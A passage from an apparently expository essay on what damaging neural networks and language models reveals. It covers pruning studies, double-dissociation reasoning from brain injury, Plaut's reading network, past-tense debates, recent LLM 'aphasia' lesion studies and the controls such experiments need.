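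Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with questions. They recorded when the model's confidence in the right answer first fell to 60% during the random training, and when it rose to 60% again during further training on right answers. The questions it relearned first tended to be the ones it had forgotten last, but the relation was weak. They suggest this is because a pretrained model can already do much of each task. Fine-tuning mostly teaches it to apply what it knows, so the order may reflect the model's state at the start rather than how hard each question is to learn. Their experiment also compares forgetting with relearning, whereas Jakobson's claim is about original acquisition. Testing his claim would require checkpoints from pretraining.

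Even if a system lost its abilities in exactly the reverse of the order it learned them, that would be little evidence about whether it has a rule or a list. The rule version of the doubling machine gets small digits right before large ones. The list version does too if it is trained on every digit equally often, because its entries for large digits have to change more. If we shrink every weight by 6%, both machines get 0 to 4 right and 5 to 9 wrong. Both lose first the digits they learned last, so the likelihood ratio between the two accounts is 1.

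Knowing which examples a network forgets easily may be more useful than knowing the order in which it forgets them. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found that the pictures networks forgot most often during training were those with the wrong labels. What a network learns about other cats doesn't help it label a picture of a cat "dog", so it has to store that picture as an exception. If a network keeps cases that fit a pattern but loses matched exceptions, that is some evidence that it stores the pattern separately from the exceptions.

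### Losses under compression

Developers often shrink a model by *pruning*, which sets some of its weights to zero. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, used this to compare recalling facts from training with using information in the prompt. They pruned four open models of 13 to 33 billion weights, without retraining them, and recorded how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value:

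| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions with no passage to consult | 30% |
| Web questions with no passage to consult | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a helpful passage | 50% |
| Search questions with a helpful passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that gives an invented answer | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification from examples in the prompt | 60% |

The pruned models therefore lost the ability to recall facts before they lost the ability to use the prompt. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared larger and smaller unpruned models. We would expect this if each fact takes up some storage of its own, while one mechanism for copying from the prompt works for many questions. The result also loosely fits the regression hypothesis, since the models in the training runs that Liu and colleagues studied learned to copy early and learned facts later.

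The 70% figure is partly misleading. In that task the model has to give the invented answer in the passage instead of the true one it learned in training. Pruning weakens its memory of the true answer, which may make the task easier. The other tasks don't have this problem, and they still show a clear difference.

Later work suggests that the order of loss depends on which weights are removed. Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could remove up to about half of the layers, mostly the deeper ones, from some open models with little effect on question-answering tests after a small amount of retraining. Their tests supplied the possible answers, whereas Jin and colleagues' models had to produce the answer. A weakened memory may be enough to recognise an answer but not to recall it. The retraining may also have restored access to facts that the models still stored, as practice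 did for the invented birthdays.

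## Damage, dissociation and the evidence from brain injury

When researchers pruned language models, the models lost the ability to recall facts before they lost the ability to use a passage in the prompt. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, would call this a *single dissociation*, because the damage impaired one ability much more than another. If a second case shows the opposite pattern, the two cases form a *double dissociation*.

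In a well-known example from reading, a patient known as KT could read regular words and invented ones perfectly, but managed only 47% of irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Bullinaria (2005) explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that some researchers concluded that people have two routes for reading aloud. On this view, KT kept a set of spelling-to-sound rules and lost much of a store of known words, while WB kept the store and lost the rules. If so, the rule account and the list account would both be true of a normal reader, each for a different part of the system.

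### From two patients to two mechanisms

The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza, in a 1986 article, and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in a 1988 book, discussed the assumptions behind such conclusions. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before their injuries, both patients' minds were organised in the same way as everyone else's.
2. This organisation has components, and an injury can damage one component while sparing others.
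3. An injured mind is the normal one with something missing or weakened, and has not built new mechanisms to compensate.
4. Patient A does worse at task 1 than at task 2, patient B does the reverse, and differences in difficulty between the tasks don't explain both results.
5. The best explanation is that task 1 depends on one component more than task 2 does, and that task 2 depends more on another.

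Any of the premises can fail. Two people may have learned to read in different ways, in which case their injuries reveal a difference between them rather than two parts of a shared system. Patients often improve rapidly after an injury, and what they relearn may change the pattern of their errors. The second premise assumes that the mind has separable components, so a double dissociation can't establish on its own that it does.

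The conclusion is also weaker than the one researchers have often drawn, which is that each task has its own *module*, a self-contained component that does one job. Shallice listed several systems that have no modules but can produce double dissociations, including map-like regions in which neighbouring points handle similar cases. For example, damage to one part of the brain's map of the visual field can blind a person to things on the left, and damage to another part can blind them to things on the right, but nobody infers that people use different methods to see left and right. The nutrient-fed list that Davies imagined would produce double dissociations in the same way.

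### Tasks that share one resource

A single dissociation is weak evidence even that there are two components. Suppose two tasks use the same resource, with task 1 needing 80% of it and task 2 needing 40%. A patient who loses half the resource will fail at task 1 but still succeed at task 2. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a damaged knee that prevents someone from running but not from walking, because running puts more strain on the same knee. The pruned language models may likewise have lost facts first because recalling them requires more of the same weights.

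In this example, no loss could impair task 2 and spare task 1. A second patient with the opposite deficit would therefore rule out this explanation, but only if we compare the patients with each other as well as comparing the tasks. Suppose that performance on task 1 declines steadily as the resource shrinks, while performance on task 2 holds up for longer and then collapses:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
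|---|---|---|
| Patient A, who has lost 30% of the resource | 70% | 95% |
| Patient B, who has lost 70% of the resource | 30% | 10% |

Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation even when both tasks depend on a single resource. Suppose patient A does better at task 2 than at task 1, and patient B does the reverse, but patient A outperforms patient B at both tasks, as we would expect if A had more of the resource left. Shallice called such cases *resource artefacts*. If performance on both tasks improves with the amount of a single resource, the patient with more of it can never do worse at either. We can therefore rule out a single resource only if each patient outperforms the other at one of the tasks. KT and WB pass this test, since KT was better at invented words and WB was apparently better at irregular ones.

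### Plaut's network

Another pair of patients also shows a double dissociation. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut reproduced this kind of double dissociation by damaging a network that had learned to read 40 words and had no part dedicated to either kind of word. The network belonged to a family of models of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people may read "forest" as "tree". The family includes the model in Plaut and Shallice (1991), *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*.

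The network had 32 units for letters, which sent signals through ten hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning. Another ten units, called *clean-up* units, exchanged signals with the units for meaning. If the letters activated most of the features of "dog" and a few wrong ones, this exchange would pull the pattern towards the correct meaning. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, so they depended more on the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the signals from the letters.

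Some invented numbers show how this produces opposite deficits. Suppose that a word gets support from the letters and from the clean-up units, and that the network reads it correctly if the total is at least 7:

| | Concrete word | Abstract word |
|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 3 + 7 = 10 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Half the support from letters lost | 1.5 + 7 = 8.5 | 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 |
| Half the support from clean-up lost | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 | 7 + 1.5 = 8.5 |

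Damaging the letter connections makes the network fail on the abstract word, and damaging the clean-up connections makes it fail on the concrete one, although the network uses both sets of connections for both words. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that, by standard neuropsychological reasoning, such a result would be evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

Each kind of damage usually, but not always, had the effect described. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either set of connections in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. This result is more radical because it means that two injuries to the same part of a system can form a double dissociation.

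Malharin and colleagues looked for both effects in a simpler network, which connected letters directly to features of meaning and the features to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then randomly removed between 10% and 80% of either the connections from the letters or those among the features. Damage to the letter connections usually hurt performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some patients did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among features produced only deficits for concrete words.

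The scoring method may have contributed to the concrete deficits. It measured the distance between the pattern of features the network produced and the correct pattern, which can be larger for words with more features. If damage switched off every feature, a word with 16 features would be at a distance of 4 from its correct pattern, and a word with four features at a distance of only 2. Checking whether the correct word was still the nearest match would reduce this problem. A patient was also counted as having a concrete deficit if performance was worse on concrete words by any amount, so some of the reversals after damage to the letter connections may be small and accidental.

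### Replies to Plaut

Bullinaria argues that when damage to one part of a network produces opposite deficits, the cause is usually the network's small size. In a small network, an output unit may receive a few large positive and negative signals that mostly cancel out. A single connection can then contribute more than the total, so removing it can reverse the answer, and which items fail depends on which connections are removed. This was common in a network he trained with 30 hidden units and rare in one with 100. In his work with Nick Chater, apparent double dissociations became single ones as networks got larger, and regular items survived damage better than irregular ones.

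Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had ten units each, so this objection may well apply to the unusual cases in which damage to one part had the opposite effect. It may also apply to the simpler network, because each word there has at most four letters, so each feature of its meaning receives at most four signals from the letter units.

The objection doesn't apply to the usual result, in which damage to two different parts has opposite effects. Bullinaria accepts that result and thinks the disagreement is about whether to call the parts modules. He suggests avoiding the word and describing what each model does. This seems sensible, but the choice of words matters if "module for concrete words" leads people to expect a part that the model doesn't use for abstract words.

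Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for discovering how the mind is organised, and that each case must be judged on its own evidence. After damage, Bullinaria's single-route reading networks reproduced KT's kind of disorder, including the tendency to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, but they couldn't reproduce WB's. So WB's failure to read invented words is better evidence for a second mechanism than KT's trouble with irregular words.

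### The past tense after brain injury

Researchers also used evidence from brain damage in the dispute over whether different systems produce "walked" and "came". In 1997, Michael Ullman and colleagues reported that people with Alzheimer's disease, and people with aphasia who spoke fluently, had more trouble with irregular past tenses. People with Parkinson's disease, and people with aphasia who spoke haltingly, had more trouble with the past tenses of regular and invented verbs. Ullman and colleagues took this as evidence that people store irregular forms in the memory they use for words and form regular ones with a separate grammatical system.

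Two years later, Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg published a network that had parts for the sounds and meanings of verbs but none for the -ed rule. Damage to the meaning part mainly impaired irregular verbs, while damage to the sound part mainly impaired invented ones. Meaning helps with irregular verbs because verbs that sound alike can have different past tenses. "Ring" becomes "rang" for a bell but "ringed" when it means "surround", and "wring" becomes "wrung". An invented verb has no meaning, so the network has to rely on its sound.

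Both sides can therefore explain the injuries with two components, but they disagree about what those components do. On one account, patients who struggle with invented verbs have lost a rule, and on the other they have trouble processing sounds. The second account has more difficulty explaining problems with familiar regular verbs, because "walk" has a meaning just as "come" does, so damage to sound processing alone needn't make "walked" harder than "came". A defender could reply that "walked" is harder to pronounce because it ends in two consonants. Irregular forms such as "slept" would help test this, since they also end in two consonants. If a patient can say "slept" but not "stepped", the final sounds are probably not the problem.

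Frequency can also produce differences that look like the loss of a rule. In a past-tense network that Virginia Marchman built in 1993, damage impaired regular verbs more than irregular ones, the opposite of what Bullinaria and Chater found. Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. To separate the effects of regularity and frequency, Bullinaria trained a network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and presented half of each group 20 times as often as the other half. Among items of equal frequency, the regular ones survived damage better. But the frequent irregular items survived better than the rare regular ones, and the network had also learned them faster.

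Bullinaria reports that frequent irregular items and rare regular ones can form a genuine double dissociation when damage is spread across a large network without modules. How quickly the network lost each group depended on the kind of damage, such as whether he removed units or connections. English irregular verbs are on average much more common than regular ones, so researchers studying patients have to compare verbs of similar frequency before they can attribute a deficit to the loss of a rule.

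### Damaged language models

Researchers have recently begun to compare damaged language models with people who have aphasia. Traditional classifications distinguish *Broca's aphasia*, in which speech is halting and grammatically simplified but comprehension is relatively good, from *Wernicke's aphasia*, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and a version of OLMo without experts. They fine-tuned copies of each on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and recorded which units (in OLMoE, the 1,024 experts) contributed most to this training. They then disabled up to 2% of the units in the original models, starting with those most strongly linked to one type of aphasia.

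The researchers adapted the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, for text. The test combines results for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Damaging the selected units lowered scores more than damaging the same number of randomly chosen units. With its Broca-linked experts disabled, OLMoE answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes".

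This shows that the selected units matter more than most, but not that damaging them reproduces either type of aphasia. The combined score measures severity, so two models could get the same score by failing in different ways. A double dissociation would require one lesion to impair speech more than comprehension and the other to do the reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two types of aphasic language apart, and it assigned 80 to 95% of the models' outputs to the intended type. But those outputs came from the fine-tuned copies, which had learned to imitate patients, not the damaged models. The lowest undamaged score was also only 0.17 points above the cut-off for aphasia, so crossing it is weak evidence of aphasia.

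*Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, selected experts by how much scores on tests of grammar or meaning fell without them. It also reports that the effects of damage resembled the two types of aphasia, and that retraining the undamaged experts restored much of the models' language. This recovery bears on the third premise above, because researchers usually test models straight after damaging them, while many patients in these comparisons had months or years to recover.

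Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared a model's errors with the location of brain damage. They used a model with 13 billion weights that can also process images, and gave it tests of picture naming and sentence completion that patients had taken. In one layer at a time, they multiplied a random share of the weights by noise:

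new weight = old weight × (1 + random number)

The researchers sorted wrong answers into six kinds, including words related in meaning, words with the wrong sounds and failures to respond. They had already used patients' errors and brain scans to build formulas that predict the amount of damage in each of 24 brain regions. They applied these formulas to the errors of each damaged model to produce a hypothetical brain injury. They then found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's and checked whether those patients' actual injuries resembled the hypothetical one more closely than the injuries of five randomly chosen patients did. The injuries of the matched patients were closer in 67.1% of cases for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion, compared with about half expected by chance. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for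 sentences.

The method would probably have produced some agreement whatever the source of the errors, because Fridriksson and colleagues checked the predictions against the same group of patients that the formulas came from. If patients who often confuse related words tend to have damage in a certain region, the formulas will predict damage there for any similar set of errors, even a random one. The same problem affects their finding that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain regions. Running invented sets of errors through the same steps would show how much of the agreement depends on the language model.

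Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They damaged five models, each with about a billion weights, by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero. The matrices belonged to the attention layers or the feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons). They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms that clinicians look for in aphasia, and to score 6,000 responses from people, a sixth of whom were controls without aphasia.

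The models and the people showed different mixtures of symptoms. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human responses and 14.4% of the models' outputs, while 10.9% of the human responses and 43.4% of the models' outputs got stuck in repetition. Failures to find a word appeared in 22.2% of the human responses but only 0.3% of the models' outputs. In a smaller set of texts that human experts had also assessed, 50 of the 306 from people fitted the pattern of a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 from models.

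Much of this difference was probably there before the damage. On prompts that asked for a story or description, the average rate of symptoms in the category that included repetition and wandering off topic was 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. For problems with meaning, the rates were 4.3% and 4.4%. Many of the lesions evidently did little, so the averages mainly describe how these small models normally write. To compare the effects of injury, one would have to subtract the intact models' symptom rates from the damaged models' rates, and the rates of people without aphasia from those of people with it.

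Roll and colleagues also found that damage to attention and feed-forward layers produced different mixtures of symptoms. They say that attention damage particularly affected sounds and fluency, while feed-forward damage led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text. Their matched comparisons don't clearly show this double dissociation, however. The eight largest differences were all in symptoms that were more common after feed-forward damage, including false starts, which are a fluency problem. A lesion's symptoms also predicted which kind of layer was damaged only slightly better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

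### Scoring, decoding and the choice of lesion

The studies' conclusions seem to conflict mostly because the studies scored damaged models differently. A damaged model can resemble some patients more than others and still be unlike all of them. Fridriksson and colleagues tested for relative resemblance. Roll and colleagues compared how often symptoms occurred and which ones occurred together, and they also found that some lesions were closer to some types of aphasia than to others. Wang and colleagues used a severity score, which doesn't test either kind of resemblance.

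The results also depend on how the models choose their words. Roll and colleagues mostly had the models pick the most probable token at each step, which encourages repetition. Under this setting, symptoms tended to occur together in somewhat similar ways in models and people, with a correlation of 0.37. When they introduced some randomness and penalised repetition, the correlation fell to 0.04. They call the lesioned models' symptoms aphasias only by analogy, and this sensitivity is a good reason for caution.

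The lesion method could still affect the results. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their overall average instead of zero, and Bullinaria reports that several kinds of random damage had much the same effect on his networks. But Wang and colleagues chose particular units throughout the model, whereas the others damaged a random share of the weights in one place. Nobody has scored the same damaged models by all three methods, so we can't measure how much the choice of lesion method contributed. It would be simple to apply Roll and colleagues' list of symptoms to the models that Wang and colleagues damaged.

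Scoring alone is less likely to explain the conflicting findings about depth. Fridriksson and colleagues found that the first five of their model's 40 layers withstood damage well, while Roll and colleagues found that early layers mattered most and that damage in the last third or so had almost no effect. The studies used models of different sizes and damaged them in different ways. A layer is a much larger part of a model with 16 layers than of one with 40. In a model with 7 billion weights, Roll and colleagues found that damaging any single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Redundant circuits may also have hidden the effect of the damage here.

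Both studies found that errors of sound were much rarer in models than in patients. The studies used different models, damage and scoring, so this finding is more secure than most of the others. Fridriksson and colleagues plausibly suggest that such errors are rare because a language model produces whole words or pieces of words and never has to assemble them from sounds.

### Controls for a lesion experiment

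None of the three studies was designed to test whether a model has learned a rule or a list. Suppose an experimenter looks for a separate -ed rule in a language model and finds one lesion that impairs the past tenses of invented verbs but spares those of irregular verbs, and a second lesion that does the reverse. Before treating this as evidence of two mechanisms, we would need to know what effects other lesions have.

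The minimum control is a random lesion of equal size, which shows whether disabling any 2% of a model's units would have had the same effect. Equal size isn't always enough, because some units contribute more than others. Wang and colleagues ranked units by their contribution throughout fine-tuning, which favours experts that process many words. Disabling about 20 random experts may do less damage because the test rarely uses several of them, which is unrelated to aphasia. A better comparison would disable random experts that are equally active, or use lesions that raise the model's general prediction loss by the same amount.

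The tasks also have to be equally difficult for the intact model, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In Bullinaria's network, an answer counted as right if the total signal to the output passed 2.2. If one task's items had signals of 3 and the other's had signals of 10, both tasks would score 100%. Damage that weakened every signal by 40% would reduce them to 1.8 and 6, and only the first task would fail. The experimenter should therefore match invented and irregular verbs by how strongly the model prefers the right form, as well as by length and, for the real verbs, frequency.

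An experimenter should also repeat each partial lesion with different random choices of what to disable. When Roll and colleagues disabled 75% of a matrix, they compared simple features of the resulting text, such as its length and variety. The average distance between lesions to different components was 2.51, only slightly more than the 2.42 between lesions to the same component with different random choices. Scoring symptoms separated the components better, with corresponding distances of 0.173 and 0.135. The experimenter should also repeat the lesion on models trained from different seeds, which none of the three studies did. The PolyPythia models would make this possible.

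Finally, the experimenter has to report every lesion tried. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions affect invented and irregular verbs equally on average, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about six will impair invented verbs by at least 25 points more than irregular ones, and about six will do the reverse. Someone who publishes only one of each will appear to have found a striking double dissociation, even though neither kind of verb has its own mechanism in the model. Studies of patients face a similar risk, because the clearest cases become well known and nobody knows how many people with similar injuries showed no dissociation. With a language model, an experimenter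 can test the same two lesions on new verbs to see whether the opposite deficits remain.
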